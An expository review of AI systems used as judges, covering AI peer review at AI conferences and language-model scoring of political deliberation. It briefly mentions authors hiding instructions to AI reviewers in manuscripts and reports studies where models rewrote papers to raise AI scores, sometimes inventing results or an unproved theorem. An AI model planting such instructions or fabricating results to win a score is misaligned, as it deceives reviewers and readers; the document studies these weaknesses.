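Scientific journals and conferences usually ask other researchers to review a paper before publishing it. There is no test of whether these reviewers are right comparable to the exam that can show whether a tutor's students learned anything, so most studies compare AI reviewers with human ones. Much of the evidence comes from the conferences where AI researchers publish most of their work, because some of them make their reviews public.

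### How far human reviewers agree

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, tested its reviewing in 2014 and 2021 by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. In 2021, each committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*). The figure for 2014 was almost the same. A paper that one committee rejected had about a 15% chance of being accepted by the other (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026, *Review Arcade*).

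These two figures imply that each committee accepted about 23% of papers. If they had chosen at random, each would have rejected 77% of the papers the other accepted, so they agreed a good deal more often than chance would predict. They made the same decision on about three-quarters of all papers, mostly rejections, and their kappa was about 0.34.

Individual reviewers agree even less. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of only 0.18 between two reviewers' scores for the same paper at ICLR 2026, another large AI conference. Averaged scores agree more. If single scores have correlation r, the average of k reviewers' scores has a correlation of kr/(1 + (k − 1)r) with the average of k other reviewers' scores. ICLR papers get about four reviews, so two such averages would have a correlation of 0.72/1.54 ≈ 0.47.

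Reviewers seem to agree more about bad papers than good ones. Hatzel and colleagues studied submissions to ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for language-technology conferences. The correlation between reviewers was 0.41 for rejected papers and 0.21 for accepted ones, though only 26 of the rejected papers had more than one review. An analysis of the 2014 NeurIPS experiment also concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

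All this limits how well any judge can appear to do. Even a judge that exactly predicted the average score from an unlimited number of ICLR reviewers could reach a correlation of only √0.18 ≈ 0.42 with a single reviewer's score.

### Where conferences already use AI reviews

AAAI, another AI conference, received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before, and recruited over 28,000 people to assess them. It also gave an AI review to all 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. A language model examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five stages. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work. It then wrote a review, criticized it and revised it. The whole process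 took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

The AI reviews were clearly labeled, and every paper still had at least two human reviewers. Because the AI reviews contained no score or recommendation, AAAI's committee got the model's criticisms without another number to rank papers by.

Authors and committee members returned 5,834 responses to a voluntary survey, rating reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents rated AI reviews better than human ones on six of nine criteria, and the largest lead was 0.67 points, for finding technical errors. They rated AI reviews worse on the other three, which were overemphasizing minor issues, making technical errors and giving unhelpful suggestions. In written comments, the most frequent complaint was that the AI was poor at judging a paper's novelty and importance. Only 13.8% of committee members said that the AI review had changed their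 view of the paper. Authors liked the AI reviews more than committee members did, perhaps partly because an AI review carried no score that could lead to their paper's rejection.

In 2025, ICLR tried a more modest role for AI. People still judged the papers, and a language model commented on their reviews to help them make their reasons clearer. Thakkar and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial covering more than 20,000 reviews. Baumann and colleagues report that 27% of the reviewers who received this feedback updated their reviews.

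Many reviewers use AI without any such system. ICLR allowed AI use in 2026, and software from the AI-detection company Pangram labeled 21% of that year's 75,800 reviews as fully AI-generated. To check these labels, Baumann and colleagues found 58 reviews that the papers' authors had claimed were AI-written. Pangram had labeled 50 of them fully AI-generated and only two fully human. This somewhat supports the labels, though the authors and the software may have relied on the same obvious signs.

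ICML 2026 let authors choose whether their reviewers could use language models to help understand papers and polish reviews. It then used watermarked PDFs to catch reviewers who had agreed not to use language models but did so anyway. It found violations in about 1% of reviews and rejected 497 papers as a result.

NeurIPS and EMNLP, a language-technology conference, both designed experiments with AI in peer review for 2026. NeurIPS planned to randomly assign reviewers to work alone, with a language model they could use freely, or with more structured AI help. Senior committee members would then assess the reviews without knowing which group each came from. This should give better evidence than AAAI's survey, whose respondents knew which reviews came from AI. EMNLP chose to show AI reviews only to authors, after they had replied to their human reviewers, and to ask them how accurate and relevant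 the AI reviews were.

### Predicting acceptance

Baumann and colleagues tested how well the scores attached to human and AI-generated reviews at ICLR 2026 predicted acceptance. They measured this with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, counting a tie as half. Random scores have an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ones have an AUC of 1. On 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind, the AUC was 0.822 for the average human score and 0.710 for the average AI score.

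This gap probably exaggerates the difference between a human reviewer and an AI one. Most of these papers seem to have had one AI review and two or three human ones, and an average of several scores is more reliable than a single score. On the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the AUC was 0.798 for human reviews and 0.751 for AI reviews. The committees also saw the scores before deciding, so the AUC partly measures which reviews they trusted. Finally, the labels apply only to the text of a review, and a reviewer who had a chatbot write the text may still have chosen the score.

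In *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, Georgantas (2026) avoids the last two problems by having models score ICLR 2026 papers independently of the conference. The scores could not have affected the decisions, and Georgantas fixed the hypotheses before comparing scores with decisions. The scores predicted the decisions with an AUC of 0.82 on 300 papers using a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, and 0.87 on 100 of them using GPT-5.4. A one-paragraph prompt asking GPT-5.4 how good each paper was did nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.80.

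These results suggest that a good model can predict acceptance about as well as a few human reviewers. But Georgantas makes the reviewing tool in the study, and the sample included an unusually large share of the conference's top papers, which are easier to tell from rejected ones. The tool's lowest scores were the most useful. Of the fifth of papers with the lowest scores, 90% had been rejected, compared with half of the whole sample.

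Like a correlation, the AUC doesn't show whether a judge is too generous. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores of 12 models with human scores on 898 papers. Most models were more generous than people. Llama 3.3 70B scored papers from one NeurIPS conference 2.4 points higher than people did on a ten-point scale, while GPT-5.4 scored ICLR papers about half a point lower. A conference that set a passing score for one model would have to reset that score whenever it changed models.

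### The quality of individual criticisms

A reviewer can reach the same verdict as the committee for bad reasons. Kim and colleagues therefore had 45 scientists spend 469 hours assessing 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. The scientists decided whether each criticism was correct, whether it was significant, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

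| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The models made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often significant. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

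However, the models could make at most five criticisms of each paper, while people could make as many as they liked. The limit may have helped the models on this measure, because a reviewer with only five points to make has little reason to mention a typo, though Kim and colleagues regard it as a handicap. The best human reviewers' criticisms were rated good in all three respects 544 times, compared with 259 times for GPT-5.2's. An author would have got about twice as many useful points from the best human reviewer, along with more trivial ones.

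The scientists could probably also tell which reviews came from AI, because the models had to support each claim with quotations in a fixed format. Significance is partly a matter of opinion. When two scientists rated the same criticism on a three-level scale, they agreed 60% of the time (kappa 0.31).

Most of the models' incorrect criticisms came from missing knowledge of a subfield's conventions, losing track of material spread across a long paper and its supplementary files, or treating minor issues as serious. A newcomer to a field might make the same mistakes. Better models will probably at least keep track of the files.

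### Finding planted errors

Researchers can also test reviewers by inserting errors into papers, so that they know what a careful reader should find. Biswas and colleagues had a language model insert 783 flaws into published AAAI papers, one at a time. Their five-stage system found 64% of the flaws, while a single prompt found 43%. The five-stage system found 76% of correctness errors but only 45% of flaws in a paper's significance, which fits the complaints in the survey.

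Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, got much worse results with two older open models, which found 12.1% of 145 planted contradictions, such as an abstract that reported a different number from the results section. Instructing the models to cross-check such claims raised this to 22.2%. The models also gave nearly the same average score, between 7.0 and 7.2 out of ten, to papers that people had clearly rejected, borderline papers and papers that people had clearly accepted. When the models received only a paper's text, half of their reviews described figures they had not seen.

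The two studies planted different kinds of errors, so the 64% and 12% results aren't a fair comparison of the systems. But a conference that wants to use AI reviewers should test its own system with planted errors. Newer models would probably do far better than the ones Alharbi tested. In the models' favor, Alharbi also found that the prestige of the authors' universities had no measurable effect on the models' scores or on the errors they found, whereas human reviewers often favor prestigious authors.

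### How similar AI reviews are

A paper has several reviewers partly so that they notice different things. Kim and colleagues compared criticisms from different reviews of the same paper and counted two as similar if they made the same complaint about the same part of it. About 3% of pairs from two human reviewers were similar, compared with 21% of pairs from two different AI models. Another model made these comparisons, but its judgments matched human labels on 93% of a test sample, and the figures are adjusted for its errors.

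Having one AI reviewer on a panel does little to reduce the variety of criticisms. The AI raised 27% of the points that a given human reviewer had raised, close to the 26% that a second human raised. About a quarter of the AI's criticisms appeared in no human review, and most of these were correct. A panel made up only of AI reviewers would miss about half of what human reviewers criticize. Three models together commented on 83% of the parts of a paper that people had criticized, but made only 46% of the same criticisms.

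Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 ICLR papers, and measured how similar the reviews were using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and wording. The average similarity between two reviews of the same paper was 0.88 for the models and 0.81 for human reviewers. The models also reused phrases across papers. "How does the method handle" appeared in 22% of Claude's reviews, while the most common phrase in human reviews appeared in under 1%.

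Using one prompt for every review probably made these reviews more alike. Among the real ICLR reviews, the average similarity between reviews of different papers was 0.486 for AI-generated reviews, whose writers presumably used many prompts and models, and 0.467 for the rest. This difference is much smaller, though it appeared in every research area.

The two models' scores also correlated with each other at 0.49, compared with 0.14 between human reviewers of the same 60 papers. This could mean that the models share biases, or that they score quality more consistently than people do. If all the scores, from models and people, reflected the same underlying quality with independent errors, the correlation between a model's score and a person's should be √(0.49 × 0.14) ≈ 0.26. It was 0.26 for GPT-5.1 but only 0.12 for Claude, which suggests that some of what the two models agreed on was not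 what human reviewers look for, though 60 papers are too few to be sure.

AI may also be making human reviews more uniform. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined about 188,000 reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS. After language models became available, reviews became longer and more fluent. They contained more summary and more comments on surface clarity, but less discussion of originality and of whether others could replicate the work. These changes were stronger in reviews with signs of AI help. Reviewers who use AI may be busier or less expert to begin with, so the models may not have caused the whole difference.

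### Acceptance and good science

A judge that predicted every decision would copy the committees' mistakes, and another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. It would also copy any prejudice the committees share, such as one against work that doesn't fit an established topic. In MacIntyre's terms, acceptance is an external good that people hope will follow internal goods.

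Model judges can also be tested against a paper's later influence, rather than against human reviewers' scores. *Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) found that open models' scores correlated more strongly with later citations, and with measures of how novel or conventional a paper's references were, than with human reviewers' scores.

This might mean that the models detect something reviewers miss. But a paper needs to be several years old to have a meaningful citation count, so the models' training data probably included discussion of the most famous papers. A fair test would use papers published after a model's training ended and wait for their citations to accumulate. Citations are also a poor measure of quality, because people often cite a paper because it is convenient or well known.

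Models may undervalue some kinds of research. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied papers that expose failures or risks of AI systems, such as bias or ways to defeat a model's safeguards. They matched each one with a paper that proposed a new method and had the same human score. Three models scored the papers on failures and risks 0.31 to 0.48 points lower on a ten-point scale. Li, Gu and colleagues suspect that training models to give positive responses makes them penalize negative findings. A field that relied on such judges would learn less about what doesn't work.

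### Raising scores by rewriting the paper

Authors can test a draft on a language model as often as they like, which they can't do with the human reviewers who will later assess it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* that tests on a fixed set of papers can overestimate how reliable AI reviewers will be in practice. Some authors have also hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts, which many conferences forbid.

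Rewriting a paper to suit the judge breaks no such rule. For each of 60 papers, Baumann and colleagues gave a language model the full source and an AI review, and had it rewrite the paper to get a higher score. They used four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. Across all 24 combinations, one rewrite raised the AI score by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale and cost about 25 cents per paper. Rewriting also made the papers more alike, raising the average similarity between their opening sections from 0.497 to 0.529.

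Baumann and colleagues call this "paper laundering" and describe the changes as cosmetic, which most of them were. For example, the rewriting added 45% more emphatic words, such as "strong" and "robust", than it removed. But the instructions also told the model to add missing content and deepen the analysis. When the researchers looked closely at five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point, they found invented experimental results in one and a new theorem with no proof in another. The scores may have risen partly because the papers seemed to contain more research.

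Hatzel and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of style. They used 984 submissions, about a third of them rejected, and a mid-sized open model, Qwen3.6-35B, as both reviewer and editor. In each of ten rounds, the model reviewed the paper and then proposed edits. In one version, it was allowed to make only cosmetic edits, and in another it was even allowed to fabricate evidence. A third version used a prompt modeled on Baumann and colleagues' prompt, without the instructions most likely to change a paper's content. For comparison, the model also reviewed the unedited papers ten times.

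| Edits over ten rounds | Score rose | Score fell |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 28% |
| Prompt modeled on Baumann and colleagues | 31% | 25% |
| Fabrication allowed | 36% | 28% |
| Cosmetic edits only | 36% | 22% |

The first row is needed to interpret the others. Even without edits, scores rose for 27% of papers because the model doesn't always give the same paper the same score. After cosmetic edits, scores rose for 36%. The edits therefore increased the share of papers whose scores rose by about nine percentage points and reduced the share whose scores fell by about six. The effect was larger for rejected papers, with scores rising for 42% and falling for 19%. Allowing the model to fabricate material didn't help more than cosmetic editing, perhaps because the model rarely did so or because the invented material contradicted the rest of the paper.

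The prompt modeled on Baumann and colleagues had a very small effect, which was not statistically significant. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about once in 80 tries. Many researchers would count that as significant, but Hatzel and colleagues had set a threshold of one in 1,000.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Random variation can't easily explain Baumann and colleagues' result, since it would lower scores about as often as it raised them and leave the average unchanged. Baumann and colleagues used stronger models, let them rewrite the whole paper at once, and gave them more freedom to add content. Together, the studies suggest that cosmetic editing affects AI scores slightly and that a rewrite by a strong model affects them more. It is unclear how much of the larger effect comes from style, because nobody has run both prompts with the same models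 and papers.

Neither study shows that the higher scores were undeserved. Clearer writing makes a paper better, and authors are supposed to revise in response to reviews. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues had people check whether AI-guided revisions had dealt with the reviewers' complaints. The revisions had resolved 81 of the 174 complaints that changes to the text could have resolved.

Human reviewers could settle this by scoring both versions without knowing which was the rewrite. If they also preferred the rewritten papers, the higher AI scores would reflect a real improvement. If they saw no difference, the rise in AI scores would be an example of Goodhart's law. Each version would need different reviewers, because anyone who had read one would recognize the other. If individual scores vary around a paper's average with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about 175 papers, each read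 once in each version, would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.45 points. That would take 350 reviews, fewer than 0.5% of the number ICLR received in 2026. The reviewers should also check for invented results, since they too might give a fluent fabrication a high score.

### Papers that AI systems wrote

The judges in the RL-XAR experiments preferred model-written sections to the published ones, and AI reviewers may have a similar preference for whole papers. Li, Gu and colleagues took 100 papers that people had submitted to ICLR and had an AI system write 100 others on the same topics. Running real experiments would have cost too much, so the system made up plausible results. The improvements it claimed could be no larger than those in the matching human papers, so that the invented results wouldn't give the AI papers an advantage.

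GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored the AI-written papers higher on average than the human-written ones, by 0.14 to 0.33 points out of ten. GPT-5.5 gave 56% of the AI papers and 47% of the human ones a score high enough for acceptance. The models had no direct way of knowing that the results were invented, and human reviewers usually take reported results on trust too. But these scores show that a reviewer who reads only the paper can prefer one with invented results.

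The human papers may also have been worse written, so Li, Gu and colleagues took 15 of the pairs and had two annotators judge each one without knowing who had written which paper. The annotators preferred the human paper in 17 of 30 judgments and the AI paper in 10, and called the other three ties. If people had no preference overall, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

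These were also the 15 pairs in which the AI paper had the largest lead in AI scores. If large leads reflected quality, people should have clearly preferred the AI papers in these pairs, and they didn't. But the AI reviewers were most likely to have made a mistake on the pairs with the largest leads, so this check can't show how biased they were on the other 85 pairs. A random sample of pairs would have been more informative.

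### Judging ideas before anyone has tested them

Funders and laboratories have to judge research before there are results to check. Akella and colleagues tested something close to this by having five open models score about 26,000 papers from only their titles, keywords and abstracts. The best model's scores correlated at just 0.15 with human reviewers' scores for the full papers. The test was harsh because the reviewers also judged how well the authors had carried out their ideas.

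*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested how well language models judge 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts' labels on 60% of pairs, and the paper estimated that a human would agree on 77%. In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so even the best model in the original test may have done little better than chance. It was also the best of several models, which makes it more likely that chance raised its score. The rerun is consistent with this explanation, and it provides no evidence that models get better at choosing research ideas as they get better at other things. The gap between the models and the human estimate is too large to be noise alone.

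The difference matters most when someone uses a judge to pick from many proposals. Suppose the quality of proposals and the judge's scores both follow a normal distribution, and the experts' labels are correct. If a judge picks the better of two random proposals with probability p, the correlation between its scores and quality is sin(π(p − ½)). This is 0.31 for a judge that is right 60% of the time and 0.75 for one that is right 77% of the time. The best-scoring of 100 proposals would then, on average, be 0.8 standard deviations above the mean with the weaker judge, 1.9 with the stronger one, and 0 with a judge that performed at chance.

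The experts' labels may be wrong too, since researchers often disagree about which ideas are promising. A laboratory could check the experts and the models by carrying out both proposals in each pair and comparing the results. It would need many pairs, because a good idea can fail when someone executes it badly, and a failed project may still teach the field more than a successful one.

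## Judging public deliberation

In deliberation, people try to settle a common question by giving one another reasons. They usually disagree about the answer, and sometimes about how to hold the discussion. No exam measures whether a parliamentary committee or a citizens' assembly deliberated well, so a judge has to start from somebody's account of what good deliberation is.

The most influential account of deliberation comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects can accept its consequences, and that people discover such norms by giving and criticizing reasons. *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) draws on Habermas to list what participants in a good discussion do: they justify their demands, consider the common good, respect one another, look for a compromise and are willing to revise their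 views.

### Turning speeches into codes

Steenbergen and colleagues built this list into the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), which trained coders apply to one speech at a time. The coders score only speeches that make a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or shouldn't be done.

| What coders score | Lowest code | Highest code |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0: the speaker objects to an interruption, or a formal decision interrupts the speech | 1: normal participation |
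| Level of justification | 0: no reason | 3: at least two complete justifications |
| Content of justification | 0: appeals to a group's interests | 2: appeals to the common good |
| Respect for the groups a policy would help | 0: only negative statements | 2: at least one positive statement |
| Respect for other people's demands | 0: only negative statements | 2: at least one positive statement |
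| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignores them | 3: explicitly values them |
| Constructive politics | 0: no attempt at compromise | 2: a compromise that fits the agenda |

In a 1998 House of Commons debate on women's issues, one member argued for taxing men and women separately because this would give abused women the courage to leave home. The argument scored 2 for level of justification because it contained one complete justification. Another member wanted parents to show receipts for a child care allowance, since otherwise they could spend it on washing machines. This scored 1 because the member never explained why that would be bad. Two of the index's creators independently coded the debate's 56 relevant speeches and agreed on 91.5% of their judgments overall, but on 73% of those about level of justification (kappa of 0.62).

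The index omits sincerity, which Habermas considered essential, because coders can't observe it. It also doesn't record whether anyone changed their mind. Some of the codes would be easy to exploit. For example, a single kind remark about farmers earns the top code for respect towards farmers, even if it comes with many insults.

A more basic objection is that deliberation is a quality of the exchange, not of any single speech. Ten members could each read out a prepared speech with two complete arguments and a polite sentence about the other side. Every speech would score well, although no member had answered another. Berk, Tomas-Valiente Jorda and colleagues tested this objection in *What is a Good Conversation?*, using discussions from three online outlets. Language models judged the quality of an exchange better when they saw the whole conversation than when they saw each comment separately,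 most clearly for reciprocity and respect. *Computational Analysis of Conversation Dynamics through Participant Responsivity* (2025) goes further by having a model identify which earlier turn each turn responds to and whether the response has substance, a method that would find almost no links between the ten prepared speeches.

### Models are better at coding manners than reasons

Early automated coding relied on a separately trained classifier for each criterion. AQuA (2024) applied 20 such classifiers to German online comments and combined the results into one score. A language model can instead work from the written codebook, as a human coder does.

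*Towards Qualitative Measurement at Scale* (Bosley, 2024) compared several models' DQI codes for speeches in the US Congress with experts' codes. The most accurate model gave the same code as the experts 68% of the time. Bosley calls the models' performance human-level, but this depends on a rough conversion in which a good human coder is off by one point on average. Random guesses would also meet this standard on a scale from 0 to 2, since they are off by an average of 0.89 points if the codes are equally common. The models are now more than two years old.

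A bachelor's thesis by Liu (2026), *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models*, reports a stricter test. Liu, a second coder and a panel of four models scored the same 200 passages from Commons debates on public safety. Liu mainly measured agreement with AC1, which corrects for chance more reliably than kappa when most passages get the same code. The table gives AC1 first and weighted kappa second.

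| | Liu and second coder | Models and Liu | Models and second coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of justification | 0.78 / 0.12 | 0.74 / 0.10 | 0.87 / 0.57 |
| Respect for groups | 0.94 / 0.25 | 0.89 / 0.23 | 0.93 / 0.40 |
| Counterarguments | 0.48 / 0.05 | 0.48 / 0.10 | 0.76 / 0.17 |

Liu concludes that the models can stand in for a human coder on justification and respect, because they agreed with Liu nearly as well as the second coder did. But Liu and the second coder hardly agreed by kappa, so matching their agreement is weak evidence. About 90% of passages got the middle code for respect, which makes a high AC1 easy to reach on that measure. On counterarguments, Liu gave the top code to 48% of passages and the second coder gave it to 1%. They read the codebook differently: Liu gave credit for reframing an objection, while the second coder wanted an explicit rebuttal. Liu reasonably blames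 the codebook's wording more than the models.

Justification was also the hardest quality to score consistently in *From DQI to C-DQI* (Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues, 2026), where six models scored 100 committee meetings of the Israeli parliament. Shizgal and colleagues measured agreement among the models with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was only 0.08 for the level of justification with the original DQI. It was 0.79 for respect and civility with another codebook, which a model had written from academic papers on deliberation.

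Shizgal and colleagues also had a model write codebooks from the transcripts alone. The six models agreed more when they used these codebooks (about 0.57 on average, against 0.40 for the DQI), and the paper recommends this approach. However, the codebooks had no criterion for justification, only criteria such as decorum, emotional control and how efficiently the chair ran the meeting. An institution that chose its codebook by how well models agreed would therefore tend to assess conduct instead of the reasons people gave. The new codebooks were also not clearly more valid. Their scores correlated at 0.59 to 0.62 with a separate model's ratings of short exchanges, compared with 0.59 for the DQI and 0.66 for the codebook based on academic papers.

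People also find it hard to code whether a comment gives reasons. *Can we use automated approaches to measure the quality of online political discussion?* (Stolwijk, Boukes and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 50 automated measures on 3,862 comments about news videos. According to the study's appendix, *Automatedly Measuring Deliberative Quality*, agreement between human coders, measured by alpha, was 0.67 on incivility but only 0.23 on rationality. With a short prompt, GPT-4o found 57% of the comments that people had coded as uncivil and 19% of those they had coded as rational. Newer models may find more, but it would be hard to tell when human coders agree so little about rationality.

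### Bias, and scores as research outcomes

A judge of political debate should not favor one party, but few of these studies checked whether their models did. Liu did not compare the models' errors by party and used only English. Shizgal and colleagues used Hebrew transcripts and acknowledge that they have not examined how the models' biases affect the scores.

A language-model judge may score speeches differently depending on the speaker's politics or dialect. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) found that several families of models were more receptive to left-leaning users than to right-leaning ones. Adapting a model to different political material could change this pattern substantially. Being receptive to a speaker differs from scoring the speaker's reasoning, but a judge that accepts one side's conclusions more readily may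 also fill in missing steps in that side's arguments. In a related task, Maarten Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that hate-speech classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. A parliament could check for both biases by having the judge score the same speech under different party labels and the same arguments in different dialects.

Researchers already use scores from language models to decide what improves deliberation. *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (2024) compares the quality of statements people make on an online platform with and without a nudge to speak. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), the main outcome is a version of the DQI scored by a language model, and people checked a random sample of 108 messages. Model scoring is much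 cheaper than human coding. But if AI guidance teaches participants to write more like a chatbot, a model judge may give them higher scores for that alone. The human check would reveal this only if it compared messages from participants with and without the guidance.

Discussions among language models can score almost as high on AQuA as deliberation among people. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) reports that 1,320 discussions among models averaged 2.94, while the human participants in Europolis, a deliberation among European citizens, averaged 2.98. The models gave reasons, showed respect and were almost never sarcastic. Their scores varied much less than people's, with a standard deviation of about 0.12 compared with 0.43. Models do well on such an index because developers train them to be courteous and to explain themselves, but the models have nothing at stake in the decision.

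### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI system for deliberation is the "Habermas Machine", which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It writes a statement for a group of people who disagree, and it optimizes for the group's approval ratings rather than for these codes.

Suppose five people consider whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each privately writes an opinion. One language model reads all five opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the statements, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The participants criticize the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to draft and select a revised one.

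The voting rule, called the Schulze method, always picks the statement that would beat every other one in a head-to-head majority vote, if there is one. That may not be the statement with the highest average rating. Suppose three of the five people would give a statement supporting a voting age of 16 a rating of 7 out of 7, and the other two would give it a 1. All five would give a more cautious statement a 5. The cautious statement has the higher average, 5.0 against 4.6, but the other wins the head-to-head vote by three to two. Better predictions of people's ratings can't settle whether to use the average or the vote, because that choice depends on how much a majority owes a minority.

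The experiments had 5,734 participants, who preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as more informative, clear and unbiased. The preference was modest, at about 56%. The mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals, so the result shows that the machine can outperform an amateur at writing such statements. Groups were less divided after the process, but groups whose members simply read one another's opinions were not.

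A system that writes group statements might favor the majority. Tessler and colleagues checked for this by using embeddings to compare the statements with what majority and minority members had written, and found that dissenting views featured prominently. This is reassuring, but an embedding mostly captures what a text is about, so a statement that described the minority's worry at length and then dismissed it could still look close to the minority's opinion. Asking minority members whether the statement represents them fairly would be a better check.

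Real participants judged the study's selected statements, which is an advantage over many cases of optimization. They would not have liked the statements if the machine had merely learned to exploit the second model's errors. But their approval doesn't establish that they deliberated well. All five people might endorse the sentence "Young people's views matter, and any change to the voting age needs careful thought" without settling anything. The high ratings for informativeness suggest that the statements were not usually this empty, at least compared with what the human mediators wrote.

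The participants also never spoke to one another. Steenbergen and colleagues want participants to listen to each other and answer each other's arguments, so by their standard much of what makes deliberation valuable was missing. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation. To test how much of this the machine preserves, each participant could write down the other side's best reason after the process, and someone from that side could mark it. If people who used the machine did no better than people who had only voted, the machine would have produced agreement without much understanding of the other side.

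### Ranking comments by their traits

Online platforms can use a judge to score far more conversations than any assembly holds. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, runs Perspective API, a service that news sites have long used to score comments for toxicity. In 2024 Jigsaw added experimental scores for "bridging attributes", such as curiosity, reasoning, compassion and personal stories. A site could use these scores to rank good comments higher instead of only hiding bad ones.

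There is some evidence that readers like the result. Emily Saltz and colleagues (2024) showed 460 American news readers mock comment sections in different orders. Under a political article, putting curious or constructive comments first made the section seem more respectful, trustworthy and interesting. The study did not test how people behave in real comment sections.

In a field experiment by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025), a browser extension reordered the X feeds of 1,256 users for ten days, using a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about two points colder. Ranking posts by a model's scores can therefore change how people feel about their opponents. But the experiment varied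 only exposure to hostility, so it doesn't show whether promoting curiosity or reasoning would help. Commenters might also learn to imitate the traits that a ranking rewards, for example by writing "I'm curious how anyone could believe this."

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the Perspective service will run only until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw won't provide direct help with moving to another tool. Language models can score the same traits, but their scores may not match Perspective's.

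### Whose idea of good deliberation?

A judge of deliberation might apply its criteria perfectly and still be unfair, because citizens disagree about the criteria. Suppose that at a city council hearing on evictions, a tenant describes how bailiffs removed her front door while her children slept, and asks the council to stop evictions in winter. A landlords' representative gives two complete arguments about housing supply and says more housing would benefit the whole city. On the DQI, the tenant gets at most a 1 for level of justification, because she supports her demand only with an illustration. The representative gets a 3, along with the top code for appealing to the common good. If the tenant tells her story without making a demand, coders don't score her at all.

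Many people would say that the tenant contributed more to the hearing. Liu notes that some theorists of democracy value testimony and emotional expression, and that others dispute ranking appeals to the common good above appeals to a group's interests. Steenbergen and colleagues acknowledge that critics also want more attention to the substance of arguments and room for humor, which can make a debate more open. They chose Habermas's theory partly because an index combining all the rival theories would have been unworkable. That choice is sensible for research that states its assumptions, but harder to defend if a government uses the scores to decide which hearings went well or whose contributions to summarize, because the government would be taking a side in a dispute among the people it serves.

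Bächtiger and Lindell point out that research had not established what score counts as high or low quality, so someone would have to choose a threshold before calling any debate good enough.

One reply is that the participants could choose the criteria. One possible method is the moral graph that Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman built from interviews. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Saffron Huang and colleagues, describes a trial closer to a vote. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. A model then used the popular principles to judge answers during training. The chatbot was about as capable as one trained on principles written by Anthropic, and less biased on a standard test.

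This shows that a public vote can produce criteria that a model judge can use. But the organizers left out proposals that groups of voters disagreed on, such as one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. The DQI gives higher scores to appeals to the common good, so such a vote might well remove one of its central criteria. A standard that keeps only what nearly everyone accepts may require little more than politeness. A majority could also vote for criteria that penalize how a minority speaks.

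Judging a debate also differs from judging a chatbot's answers, and a trial would have to let participants set the criteria for their own discussion. A citizens' assembly could do this fairly easily. Before the first session, members would choose their criteria, and organizers would keep the two or three most popular sets instead of merging them. A language-model judge would score every session under each set. If all the sets ranked the sessions nearly the same way, the dispute over criteria would matter little for that assembly. If the rankings differed, the organizers could publish them side by side and let the members debate why.

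## Keeping a judge valid once people work to its scores

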